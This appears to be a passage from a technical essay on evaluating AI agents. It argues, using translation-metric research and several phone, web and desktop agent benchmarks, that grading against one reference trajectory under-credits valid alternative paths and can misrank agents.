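If the style of the reference is the problem, a reference in a different style should produce a different ranking. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested this in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, using the English-to-German news task from the 2019 round of WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems. The test has 1,997 sentences and an official reference translation.

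Freitag and colleagues commissioned an additional translation from ten professional linguists, who were native speakers of German. The linguists could not use machine translation, and software stopped them from copying and pasting. A different group of linguists then paraphrased both the official and the additional translation. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrasers made only minor changes, which hardly affected the scores. So the researchers told them to change as much as they could without altering the meaning, and suggested starting the sentence at a different point, using synonyms and changing the structure.

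They then took three systems whose quality BLEU was likely to misjudge. The first learned only from bitext, which is sentences paired with their translations. The second added automatic post-editing. The third used back-translation, in which developers machine-translate ordinary German text into English and train the system to reproduce the German, so it learns from German that was not translated from English. Human raters scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the meaning of the source, with three ratings per sentence.

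| | Bitext only | Automatic post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of the official reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

The system that humans liked least scored highest against the official reference. Changing only the wording of the reference, by paraphrasing it, put the three systems in the order humans preferred.

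The evidence that the official reference was biased is stronger than the evidence that the paraphrase was accurate. Against the official reference, the bitext system scored 4.8 points higher than a system that people rated above it. Against the paraphrase, neighbouring systems differ by only 0.2 points, and three systems would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Results from the other paraphrased set agree, but they aren't an independent check because that set reuses many of the same sentences.

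A more accurate reference did not solve the problem. For the "better-rated" rows, Freitag and colleagues took whichever of two versions of each sentence raters had scored higher. The resulting set of ordinary translations had an average rating of 92.8, compared with 85.3 for the official reference, but it still put the bitext system first. The paraphrase of the official reference was rated 81.8. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of this deficit is an artefact, because raters find it easier to check a translation that follows the source's word order.

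They also looked at which word runs matched most often. For Facebook's entry in the 2019 contest, the most frequent four-word match with a standard reference was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. Such phrases match when a system keeps the sentence structure of the source. Against the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were runs such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", with three. Matches like these are much rarer, which explains why the scores are so low, but they have more to do with what the sentence is about.

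### Where the ranking broke down

Across all 22 systems in the 2019 contest, BLEU with the official reference seems to agree fairly well with the human ranking. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It was 0.72 with the official reference and 0.79 with a paraphrase of that reference. In the 2018 contest, the figures were 0.75 and 0.91. Paraphrasing the reference also improved most of the other metrics they tried, but scoring against several references at once did no better than using the best single one.

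A correlation like 0.72 makes BLEU look better than it is, because the contest included systems of very different quality and almost any measure can separate the strong from the weak. The correlation broke down among the good systems, where comparison is harder and more useful. Of the seven systems that humans rated best, Facebook's had the highest human score but ranked sixth on BLEU, with 43.6. The system with the highest BLEU score, 46.0, ranked fourth with the human raters.

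Seven systems form 21 pairs. BLEU with the official reference put 12 pairs in the same order as the human raters, put 8 in the opposite order and tied one, which is only a little better than chance. With the paraphrased reference, it got 19 pairs right and none wrong, with two ties. These counts are less precise than they look, because three of the seven systems had nearly identical human scores (0.214, 0.213 and 0.208) and another group of raters might well have ordered them differently. But Facebook's lead in the human scores was clear, and BLEU with the official reference did not show it.

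Freitag and colleagues worried, like the critics of 2006, that researchers had been discarding good ideas. Back-translation seemed to make results worse in the three-system test, and a team that relied on BLEU might have dropped it.

### What carries over to agents

A recorded trajectory also has a style. A human demonstrator may prefer menus to search, and a developer may habitually look up the customer before the order. A reference-based score gives an agent with the same habits an advantage unrelated to whether it completes the task.

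A system is most likely to acquire those habits by learning from the same source as the reference. The statistical systems in the Systran comparison had trained on the same collection that supplied the test. An agent is in a similar position if it was trained on one set of human demonstrations and tested on others by the same annotators, or if its own saved run became the reference. Callison-Burch and colleagues' advice on BLEU seems sensible here too. A reference path is a reasonable way to track small changes to one agent, but a risky way to compare agents that different companies trained on different data.

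The analogy is weaker in other respects, because an agent's actions change its environment and therefore what it should do next. A translator who writes "responsible for" instead of "in charge of" loses the n-grams around that phrase but can still match the rest of the sentence. In the refund example, an agent that calls `refund_order` has already paid the customer, so calling `issue_refund` to match the reference would pay them twice. One early choice can make many of the remaining reference steps unnecessary or harmful, so a valid path may lose far more marks than a paraphrase would. Offline evaluation avoids some of this by returning the agent to the reference path after each step.

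Alternative references are also harder to write for trajectories than for translations, because actions have effects. A linguist can paraphrase a sentence without running anything, but someone who writes an alternative trajectory has to run it to see whether it works, then check that it broke no rules.

Many agents, however, have fewer valid paths than a sentence has valid translations. An agent with five tools and a strict policy may have only two or three, while ten people translated even the short airport sentence ten different ways. The translation results show that the bias can be large enough to rank the worst system first, but we can't use them to estimate how large it is for agents.

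The most important difference is that a program can often check the result of an agent task, while translation has no result so definite. Koehn reports that judges rating translations in the 2007 contest had an agreement score of only 0.250 for fluency and 0.226 for adequacy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The organisers later tried something closer to an outcome test. One person, who couldn't see the source, edited a translation to make it fluent, and another judged whether the edited version still had the right meaning. Agreement rose to 0.549. But even when the editor started from a professional human translation, the judges accepted only 69% of the English-to-Spanish sentences.

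By contrast, querying the shop's database about the $35 refund gives the same answer every time. A tester can therefore collect the runs that refunded the right amount, remove those that broke a rule, and count how many of the rest would have failed when graded against the reference path. Translation researchers needed thousands of human ratings to learn as much about BLEU.

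## When lost marks turn into a wrong ranking

Under-credit is the loss of marks on valid paths because they differ from the reference. Misranking means that the order of agents by score differs from their order by true success. Under-credit causes misranking only if the better agent loses more marks than its rival and the difference is larger than its true lead. If grading against one reference takes ten points from every agent, all the scores are too low, but a developer who picks the top scorer still picks the best agent.

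Lost marks don't always change the ranking. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on geographic information systems, the software analysts use to work with maps and location data. It measures what share of the required operations each agent performed and how often the agent's output was exactly right. Agents covered 68–83% of the operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. Even so, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99, and the same three models led on both. *GISAgentBench* acknowledges that a task can have many equally valid trajectories, so agents probably lost some marks for valid alternatives, but this didn't change which models led.

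### The condition for a reversal

At each step, an agent takes the reference action with probability $M$, another valid action with probability $\eta$, or an invalid action. Step accuracy measures only $M$, but the true rate of valid steps is $M+\eta$.

Suppose agent A has the higher step accuracy, so $M_A>M_B$. Agent B nevertheless takes valid steps more often if $M_B+\eta_B>M_A+\eta_A$, which rearranges to

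$$\eta_B-\eta_A>M_A-M_B$$

B's surplus of valid departures has to exceed A's lead in matches. If both agents depart equally often, the left side is zero and the order stands, however large $\eta$ is. Here is a made-up pair for which the order flips:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the reference action ($M$) | 80% | 60% |
| Takes another valid action ($\eta$) | 5% | 35% |
| Takes an invalid action | 15% | 5% |
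| Valid steps ($M+\eta$) | 85% | 95% |
| Ten steps in a row match the reference | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| Ten steps in a row are valid | 19.7% | 59.9% |

Step accuracy puts A 20 points ahead, but B's rate of valid departures is 30 points higher, so B is more likely to take a correct step (95% versus 85%). If a task takes ten steps and errors at different steps are independent and can't be repaired, A succeeds with probability $0.85^{10}$, about 20%, and B with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. Requiring an exact match for the whole path distorts the comparison even more than step accuracy does, because it passes A about 18 times as often as B, although B completes three times as many tasks.

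The number of steps doesn't affect which agent is better in this model, but it does affect how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong one. B's advantage is 10 points on a one-step task and 40 points on a ten-step task. A larger test wouldn't reveal the problem. On 1,000 independent steps, a gap of 20 points is about ten times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would strongly favour the worse agent.

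The assumption of independent errors can change the ranking. An agent that misunderstands a task will probably get many of its steps wrong, so its errors may cluster. If all of A's errors fell in the same 15% of tasks, A would complete the other 85%. If each of B's errors fell in a different task, half of B's tasks would contain an error, and B would complete only 50%. A would then be the better agent, even with the same step-by-step figures. The inequality therefore shows which agent takes valid steps more often, but it shows which completes more tasks only if the two agents' errors cluster to a similar degree.

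Agents can also repair errors. A phone agent that opens the wrong menu can usually press "back". *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises step-by-step matching for ignoring this ability as well as alternative paths. *UItron* (2025) found that agents did better online than offline and attributed this to their freedom to explore and recover, since a single failed step in an offline test fails the whole task. To match B through repairs, A would have to fix two out of three errors while B fixed none. That seems unlikely for two agents of the same kind, but less so if only one checks its own work.

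Recovery takes extra steps, so it should matter less when the step limit is low. *OpenCUA* (2025) makes this argument and reports a clear positive correlation between offline step scores and online success under a 15-step limit. But its offline test accepts several valid actions at each step, so the result doesn't show that scores against a single reference would correlate as strongly.

### The GUI-Libra bound

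Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a paper on training agents that operate screens, used the same split between $M$ and $\eta$ to work out when an offline score predicts online success. In their set-up, a state $s$ includes the instruction, the current screen and what the agent has done so far. Each state has a set $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ of valid actions, and the demonstration contains just one of them, $\tilde a(s)$. The grader gives an action $a$ the reward

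$$\tilde r(s,a)=\mathbf{1}[a=\tilde a(s)]$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They call this reward "partially verifiable", because a 1 shows that the action was valid but a 0 doesn't show that it was invalid.

Even the first half of that is true only if the demonstrations are correct. When Yang and colleagues checked 500 steps sampled from AndroidControl, a popular collection of phone demonstrations, they discarded about a fifth because the recorded action didn't fit its description. An agent can earn a mark at such a step by copying a mistake.

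Their theorem gives a minimum for the agent's probability of success:

$$J\;\ge\;1-H\cdot C\cdot(1-M-\eta)$$

- $J$ is the probability that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.
- $M$ is step accuracy, averaged over the states in the demonstrations.
- $\eta$ is the average probability, over the same states, that the agent takes a valid action other than the demonstrated one. This makes $1-M-\eta$ its rate of invalid actions there.
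- $C$, the mismatch coefficient, measures how far the agent's states differ from the demonstrated ones.

The mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio

$$C=\max_{t,\,s}\frac{d_t(s)}{d_\mu(s)}$$

where $d_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $d_\mu(s)$ is that state's share of the demonstrations. If an agent is three times as likely to be on some error page at step four as the demonstrations would suggest, $C$ is at least 3.

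The theorem assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action. It also assumes that the agent never enters a state missing from the demonstrations, because $C$ would then require dividing by zero.

Because every failure involves an invalid action, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the $H$ steps. On the demonstrated states, the probability of an invalid action averages $1-M-\eta$. The agent may visit states where it does badly more often than the demonstrations do, but never more than $C$ times as often for any state at any step. So the probability of an invalid action at any step is at most $C(1-M-\eta)$, and summing over the $H$ steps gives the bound.

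An offline test reports $M$ but not $\eta$ or $C$. If these are about the same for every agent, a higher $M$ means a better guarantee. Yang and colleagues give a one-step example of what happens when $\eta$ varies. One agent takes the demonstrated action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. For a second agent, the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. The second agent has twice the step accuracy, but it succeeds only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. When a task has one step and one right answer, such as clicking a named button, $\eta$ is zero and this reversal can't happen.

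For ten-step tasks with $C=1$, the bound for agent B in the table is $1-10\times0.05=50\%$, which is reasonably close to the 60% that follows from independent errors. For agent A it is $1-10\times0.15=-50\%$, which gives no information because a probability can't be negative. Even two informative lower bounds couldn't rank the agents, because either agent may do much better than its minimum. For example, A could reach 85% if its errors were clustered.

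Setting $C=1$ is also generous. Suppose a task has ten different screens, always in the same order. Each screen makes up a tenth of the demonstrated states, but an agent that copies the demonstration perfectly is certain to be on the first screen at step one. Its $C$ is therefore 10, even though it visits exactly the demonstrated states. With $C=10$, the bound for B falls to −400%. Pooling the agent's states over all ten steps before taking the ratio avoids this. The proof still works, and the agent's ratio becomes 1. But B's guarantee still disappears once the pooled ratio reaches 2.

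The assumption about failed runs is mostly harmless, but an agent can fail without any clearly invalid action if its steps are sensible but make such slow progress that it reaches the step limit. The assumption about states is much more doubtful, because an agent with a new strategy will often reach screens that no demonstrator saw.

### Plans that need several unusual steps

Suppose the task is to turn on a phone's dark theme, starting from the settings menu. The reference opens "Display", then "Appearance", then turns on the switch. The agent tends instead to tap the search box, type "dark theme", open the result and turn on the switch there.

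In an offline test, the agent taps the search box and gets no credit. What should it see next? No one recorded the search screen. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, express the problem as an equation:

$$S_{t+1}=\begin{cases}S^*_{t+1} & \text{if the agent's action matches the reference}\\ \text{None} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $S^*_{t+1}$ is the next recorded screen. After a mismatch, the scorer can stop or put the agent back on the reference path, as in the offline version of the refund example. Once back on the path, a sensible agent taps "Appearance", turns on the switch and scores 2/3, but we still don't know whether the search would have worked.

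Accepting more actions at each step helps only with the first move of an alternative path. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) built *MobiBench* from 508 phone tasks in existing datasets and had annotators list the valid alternatives on every screen. Its scorer could credit the agent for tapping the search box, but it would then record the default action in the history and show the next default screen, so the agent would never get to type "dark theme".

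This can also make an agent look too good. Im and colleagues found that their method tended to overestimate success on tasks with crowded screens. Annotators usually record the shortest route, so when an agent picks a longer valid one, the method puts it back on the easier recorded route and it never has to complete the longer one. The method also can't test whether an agent recovers from mistakes, since the agent never sees their results.

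*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, goes further by merging several demonstrations of a task into a graph of screens. An agent can leave one demonstrator's route and finish on another's, but it still can't follow a route that no demonstrator took.

The search screen doesn't appear in the demonstrations, so $C$ in the GUI-Libra theorem is undefined and there is no guarantee. $\eta$ also becomes harder to interpret, because it is an average over demonstrated screens and so includes the tap on the search box but none of the steps that would follow. B's 35% might consist of small detours that lead straight back to the reference path, or of first steps in long plans of its own. The estimate of 60% success assumes that B is as reliable later in those plans as on the demonstrated screens, which an offline test can't check.

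### When a reversal is likely

Reversals are easiest between agents of similar strength, because a small lead in matches takes only a small difference in $\eta$ to overturn. Im and colleagues graded two models, each in its best configuration, both with the alternatives they had listed and against a single path:

| Model | Success with alternatives accepted | Success against a single path |
|---|---|---|
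| GPT-4.1 | 42.7% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7% | 23.0% |

Single-path grading kept GPT-4.1 ahead of GPT-4.1 mini but cut its lead from ten points to about four. A model that trailed GPT-4.1 by only five points and lost as few marks as GPT-4.1 mini did would have finished ahead of GPT-4.1. In the 2019 translation contest, BLEU similarly ranked the whole field fairly well but ranked the best seven systems little better than chance.

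For a ranking to reverse, tasks must also offer enough valid routes. If only a share $q$ of steps has a valid alternative, $\eta$ can't exceed $q$, so a lead of $q$ or more in step accuracy can't be reversed. Tool-calling agents may have few such alternatives. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which grades agents by the effects of their tool calls, has 4,651 checkpoints that require a particular effect, and 15.5% of them accept two or more interchangeable tools. If a grader accepted only one tool at each checkpoint, an agent could lose at most 15.5 points by choosing another. That would be enough to reorder many leaderboards, but not to put a very weak agent above a very strong one. An agent could lose further marks by making its calls in a different order.

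Phone screens offer more choice. Im and colleagues counted an average of 2.95 valid actions per step and calculated that a single-path test has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That figure would apply to an agent that chose among the valid actions at random, which real agents clearly don't do. Tasks average eight steps, and a random chooser would almost never match the recorded action eight times in a row, but GPT-4.1 kept nearly two-thirds of its successes under single-path grading. The recorded action is often the obvious one, and most agents will choose it.

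Strict matching raises the risk because it moves valid actions from $M$ to $\eta$. A grader that checks which calls an agent made in the same turn may deduct marks if the agent makes two independent lookups in separate turns. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit that scores turn structure in this way, acknowledges that such a run can be functionally correct. The toolkit also puts the name of any non-default argument-comparison rule in the score's name, so that users don't average strict and lenient results together.

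If a more lenient rule accepts a fraction $f$ of each agent's valid alternatives, A scores $80+5f$ and B scores $60+35f$, so the rule corrects their ranking only when $f$ exceeds two-thirds. If the rule is more lenient because it ignores arguments, it may also accept errors, like the $53 refund.

Training on the reference style gave the statistical translation systems their edge over Systran on BLEU, and it can raise agents' scores in the same way. Suppose that before training, A took the reference action 60% of the time, another valid action 25% of the time and an invalid one 15% of the time. Training that rewards only matches with the reference could change these figures to the 80%, 5% and 15% in the table. A's step accuracy would rise by 20 points while its error rate stayed the same.

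Something like this may have happened when Lu and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B by offline reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for matching recorded actions. Its step accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its success on 150 live web tasks fell from 28.8% to 19.8%. On three other live tests, the changes were +4.1, +0.8 and −0.7 points, so the fall on web tasks isn't typical. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the fall to the model having learned to work from the demonstrators' history rather than its own and to consider only the next step. Both effects could be present, and we can't separate them using these scores.

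Lost marks do the most damage to a ranking when better agents depart from the reference more often. In the comparison by Im and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 36% of its successes to single-path grading and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini lost about 30%. In the translation experiments, the back-translation system that people liked best scored below the one they liked least. But if demonstrators are skilled, a better agent may resemble them more, and under-credit would then exaggerate its lead.

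Models that reason before acting may be especially likely to lose marks for valid alternatives. Qu and colleagues sampled models' actions hundreds of times at each step and found that explicit reasoning spread their choices over more options. Reasoning lowered the match rate with one try but raised it with eight. They conclude that reasoning widens the range of viable paths. The extra options could equally be mistakes, because the scorer doesn't distinguish valid departures from the reference from invalid ones.

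Two models in their data ranked in opposite orders offline and online. Averaged over five offline benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 56.7% of reference steps and the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched 54.5%. On AndroidWorld, where agents operate a live simulated phone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 13.0% of tasks and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completed 52.0%. It is unclear how much of this reversal is due to valid alternative paths, because the offline and online tasks were different and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking may also be better at recovering from errors.

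## What agent benchmarks show

When an agent's score against a reference differs from its live success, the two were usually measured on different tasks or software, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the grading method. Grading the same runs both ways avoids most of this problem, but few studies do it. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for phone agents.

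### The same phone runs graded twice

Wu and colleagues explain their scores with three example tasks:

| Task | What the agent did | What the reference did |
|---|---|---|
| Find today's gold price | Searched for "Gold Price" | Searched for "Today's Gold Price" |
| Turn on night mode | Opened "Setting" on the way to "Display Mode" | Went straight to "Display Mode" |
| Add a black tea latte to the cart | Searched for "Black tea Latte" | Searched for "Latte" |

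All three runs reach the page where the reference ends, so they count as successes. None fully matches the reference, because a full match requires the right screen location and the right text at every step. The gold-price run would match if only location counted. In the night-mode run, the agent made every tap in the reference plus one more. After the extra tap, its steps no longer lined up with the reference, so it got credit for only one step of three.

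The full test uses Mobile3M, a collection of screens from 49 apps. It records the page that each available action leads to, so an agent can leave the reference path and still see what happens next. On 2,689 tasks, Wu and colleagues' agent reached the final page in 54.1% and matched the whole reference in 33.5%. Every full match ends on the right page, so a grader that required a full match would reject about 38% of the successful runs. The false-rejection rate may be somewhat lower, because the success check passes runs that reach the key page and then carry on, and it might pass runs that changed an unrelated setting on the way.

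Six other fine-tuned agents took the same test, and a full-match grader would have rejected between 36% and 45% of their successes. Because these losses were so similar, ranking the seven agents by full matches gave the same order as ranking them by success, except that two agents with nearly equal success tied on full matches. All seven were trained on the same set of tasks, so they probably acted in similar ways.

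Wu and colleagues' agent inspects the page after each action and can go back and try something else. Without this ability, it succeeded on 48.5% of tasks and fully matched 29.6%, a gap of 18.9 points. With it, the gap was 20.6 points, so this kind of error recovery explains little of the gap. However, an agent without the ability could still have repaired some mistakes with ordinary clicks.

### The same web tasks offline and live

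Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* that non-standard evaluation makes results hard to compare across publications. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) avoids part of this problem by grading web agents on the same 90 tasks offline and on live websites.

The strict offline evaluation counted a task as a success only if every predicted action matched the reference. A looser version allowed one mismatch. In the online evaluation, a person monitored the agent for actions with real consequences and judged whether it had completed the task. The researchers rewrote only the tasks that were out of date, for example by changing flight dates. The online success rate was much higher than the strict offline rate, which the researchers attributed to tasks that had several workable plans when the reference recorded only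 one.

Recovery from errors probably explains part of the difference, since strict offline grading also fails an agent that would have repaired its mistake. The size of the difference therefore doesn't show how much comes from recovery and how much from rejecting valid alternative paths.

In the same experiments, FLAN-T5-XL, a fairly small Google model trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations, had much higher step accuracy than GPT-4. On the live websites, however, GPT-4 completed 4.4 percentage points more tasks. That is a lead of only four tasks out of 90, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the better agent, but it does contradict the step scores, which had suggested that GPT-4 would be far worse.

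Using different measures can also create a gap between offline and online scores. *WebCanvas* (2024) compared offline and online results for MindAct, a web agent trained on the same kind of demonstrations. It points out that the offline test compared each action with the reference, while the online test checked whether the agent had reached certain intermediate states. Even within the online test, one version of GPT-4 scored 48.8% for reaching those states and 23.1% for completing whole tasks.

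### A narrow reversal on the desktop

The best-known desktop example comes from *OpenCUA*, which presents a family of open models and AgentNet, a large collection of human demonstrations. The researchers held back 100 of the demonstrated tasks to make an offline test, AgentNetBench. They also ran the models on OSWorld-Verified, a set of about 360 live tasks on Ubuntu, with a step limit.

| Model | Step accuracy, AgentNetBench | Live success, 15 steps | Live success, 50 steps | Live success, 100 steps |
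|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | not reported | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | not reported | 3.9% |

OpenCUA-7B scores 2.1 points higher than OpenAI's agent in offline evaluation but 3.2 points lower in live evaluation with a 50-step limit. The live gap is only about 12 tasks, but all three of OpenCUA-7B's runs at that limit (27.7% to 28.8%) scored below OpenAI's 31.3%. The order is less certain with a 15-step limit, because OpenCUA-7B's best run reached 26.2%.

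OpenCUA-7B was trained on other demonstrations from the same collection, and the researchers say its offline score is relatively high because the model already knew the subject matter and the set of actions. Failure to credit valid alternative actions is a less likely explanation, partly because AgentNetBench accepts several actions at each step.

The operating systems also differ. AgentNetBench has 61 Windows tasks, 39 macOS tasks and no Ubuntu tasks. OpenCUA-7B's training data included plenty of Ubuntu, so the operating system in the live tests was not new to it. But in a separate experiment, models trained on Ubuntu demonstrations did better on OSWorld, and models trained on Windows and macOS demonstrations did better on AgentNetBench. Two models could therefore rank in the opposite order on these tests because of their training data, even if the offline grader never rejected a valid action.

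Another cause is how the offline average weights different actions. OpenCUA-7B was better than OpenAI's agent at clicking and typing, but it ended the task at the right moment only 44.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent. An agent stops only once per task, so this weakness hardly affects an average over all steps. It may matter a lot in live use, where an agent that keeps going after finishing the task can undo its own work. If clicking, typing and stopping had equal weight, OpenAI's agent would lead offline by 69.7% to 61.8%.

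The table is still consistent with the positive correlation that *OpenCUA* reports between offline and live scores. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, nine are in the same order on AgentNetBench and on the 15-step live test. However, most of these pairs are far apart, so almost any reasonable test would order them correctly, as BLEU did for the whole field of translation systems. The offline score is also a poor guide to the size of a difference in live performance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B trails OpenAI's agent by six points offline but completes only about a sixth as many live tasks.

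### Larger reversals on phones

Yang and colleagues, whose theorem appeared in the previous section, tested their GUI-Libra models and several others on phone tasks. They used AndroidControl-v2, their corrected version of AndroidControl, for the offline test and AndroidWorld, with at most 20 steps, for the live test.

| Agent | Step accuracy, AndroidControl-v2 | Live success, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
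| GUI-Libra-7B | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.3% | 27.0% |

GUI-Libra-7B scores 6.5 points higher than GPT-5-mini offline but 11.3 points lower live. This reversal is much larger than the one between OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI's agent, but it also has other possible explanations. The GUI-Libra models were trained on AndroidControl demonstrations. The GPT models ran with UGround, a second model that finds the right place on the screen, and they may also have been better at recovering from errors.

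Qwen3-VL-4B ran without a second model, which makes it a fairer comparison for GUI-Libra-3B. GUI-Libra-3B scored eight points higher offline but 1.8 points lower live. The live difference amounts to about two tasks, so the two models performed about equally there despite GUI-Libra-3B's clear offline lead.

Yang and colleagues also tested a 3B model with and without written reasoning before each action. The model had learned from demonstrations but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. With reasoning, it matched 32.0% of steps in an offline web test and completed 13.0% of live phone tasks. Without reasoning, it matched 37.1% of the web steps but completed only 8.7% of the phone tasks. A developer who looked only at the web score would have turned the reasoning off. However, on AndroidControl-v2, an offline phone test, removing the reasoning lowered step accuracy from 44.5% to 42.7%,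 so the disagreement may have more to do with the difference between web pages and phones than with the difference between offline and online grading.

### When offline scores predict live success

The GUI-Libra models learn in two stages. They first imitate recorded actions and then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. At each recorded step, the model proposes eight actions. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, an action earns 1 if it matches the demonstration and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each reward $r_k$ with the average of the eight:

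$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive $A_k$ and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. A valid alternative earns 0, so training discourages it just as it would a mistake.

Yang and colleagues limit this damage with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's action probabilities move further from those it had at the start of reinforcement learning. In their theorem's terms, the penalty restrains changes in how often the model takes valid alternatives and in which screens it visits. If neither changes much during training, step accuracy should be a better guide to live success.

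To test this, they trained 3B and 7B models with and without the penalty, from the same starting points. They saved checkpoints of each model during training and scored them all on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld.

| Training | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rank orders agree. Training rewards rose similarly with and without the penalty, but without it, the models got worse on both tests while their training reward was still rising.

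The difference between the correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 is uncertain. The published significance levels imply about 14 saved versions in each group, and with so few, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.11. The test also assumes that the versions are independent, which versions saved from the same training run are not. A stronger penalty isn't always better. The 3B model completed 21.7% of live tasks without a penalty, 25.2% with a small penalty and 20.0% with a penalty fifty times larger.

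These correlations also come from successive versions of two closely related models. They support using an offline score to follow one agent's progress, as Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended for BLEU, but not using it to compare agents from different developers. The reversal between GUI-Libra-7B and GPT-5-mini suggests that such comparisons are unreliable.

Yang and colleagues' other remedy is to give less weight to doubtful negative rewards. They multiply every negative $A_k$ by

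$$\lambda=\min(\lambda_0+\kappa\hat p,\;1)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the eight proposals that matched the demonstration, and the developer chooses $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$. Take $\lambda_0=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$ as an illustration. If two of the eight proposals match, each mismatch has an $A_k$ of −0.58, and the rule shrinks it to −0.43. If six match, each mismatch has an $A_k$ of −1.73, and the rule leaves it alone.

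The reasoning is that a model whose proposals rarely match may have found other valid actions, while a model that nearly always matches is probably making a mistake when it doesn't. But a model that has misunderstood the screen will also match rarely, and the rule is then too lenient on real errors. The rule can't separate the two cases because it relies on the same comparison with a single demonstration that caused the problem.

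For the 4B model, the rule raised live success from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, a gain of about four tasks, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of web tasks. Yang and colleagues also found the rule sensitive to its settings. The gains are consistent with the idea that ordinary training had been penalising valid actions, but they are too small to confirm it.

### Separating the causes

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, whose explanation by recovery appeared in the previous section, tested three agents on popular Chinese phone apps:

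| Agent | Tasks completed offline | Tasks completed online |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three scores rose and their order stayed the same. Recovery is a plausible cause, but valid alternative paths would also raise scores, and the choice of tasks might too. Zeng and colleagues kept 86 of the 109 offline tasks for the online test because some apps had problems with automatic login. In the extreme case where UItron-7B failed all 23 excluded tasks offline, its offline success rate on the remaining 86 would have been about 51%, higher than its online score. The online test also relied on GPT-4o to judge whether each run succeeded.

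Separating recovery from under-credit requires checking the step where the agent left the reference path. The later success is a recovery if that step was a mistake that the agent repaired, but the lost marks are under-credit if the step was valid. An automatic count can confuse the two. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) defines a recovery as an action that fulfils a later step in the human reference. This definition would correctly count an agent that opens the wrong page and then returns to the path. But it could also count a harmless detour, and it would miss an agent that repaired its mistake and finished by another route.

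Valid routes can also differ in how likely an agent is to complete them. *OpenCUA* reports that one of its models, when asked to reopen a closed browser tab, sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes went through the history menu. Both routes are valid, but the menu takes many more steps and gives the agent more chances to fail. An offline grader that accepted the first click on the menu would not test whether the agent could finish.

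The format of an agent's actions can also have a large effect on its score. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o alone had a step accuracy of 20.8% on AndroidControl, and 48.4% when UGround turned its descriptions into screen positions. UGround helped GPT-4o express its choices as clicks in the right place, but didn't make it better at choosing valid paths. Comparing offline results for GPT-4o alone with live results for GPT-4o and UGround would therefore exaggerate any gap between the two kinds of test.

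The comparisons differ in how well they rule out these other causes:

| Agents compared | Order offline and live | Same tasks in both? | Possible causes besides under-credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven phone agents on Mobile3M | Same, apart from one tie | Yes | Lenient success check |
| Three agents on Chinese phone apps | Same | Mostly | Recovery, dropped tasks, GPT-4o as judge |
| FLAN-T5-XL and GPT-4 | Reversed | Partly | Familiar training data, recovery |
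| OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI's agent | Reversed, narrowly | No | Familiar training data, operating system, stopping |
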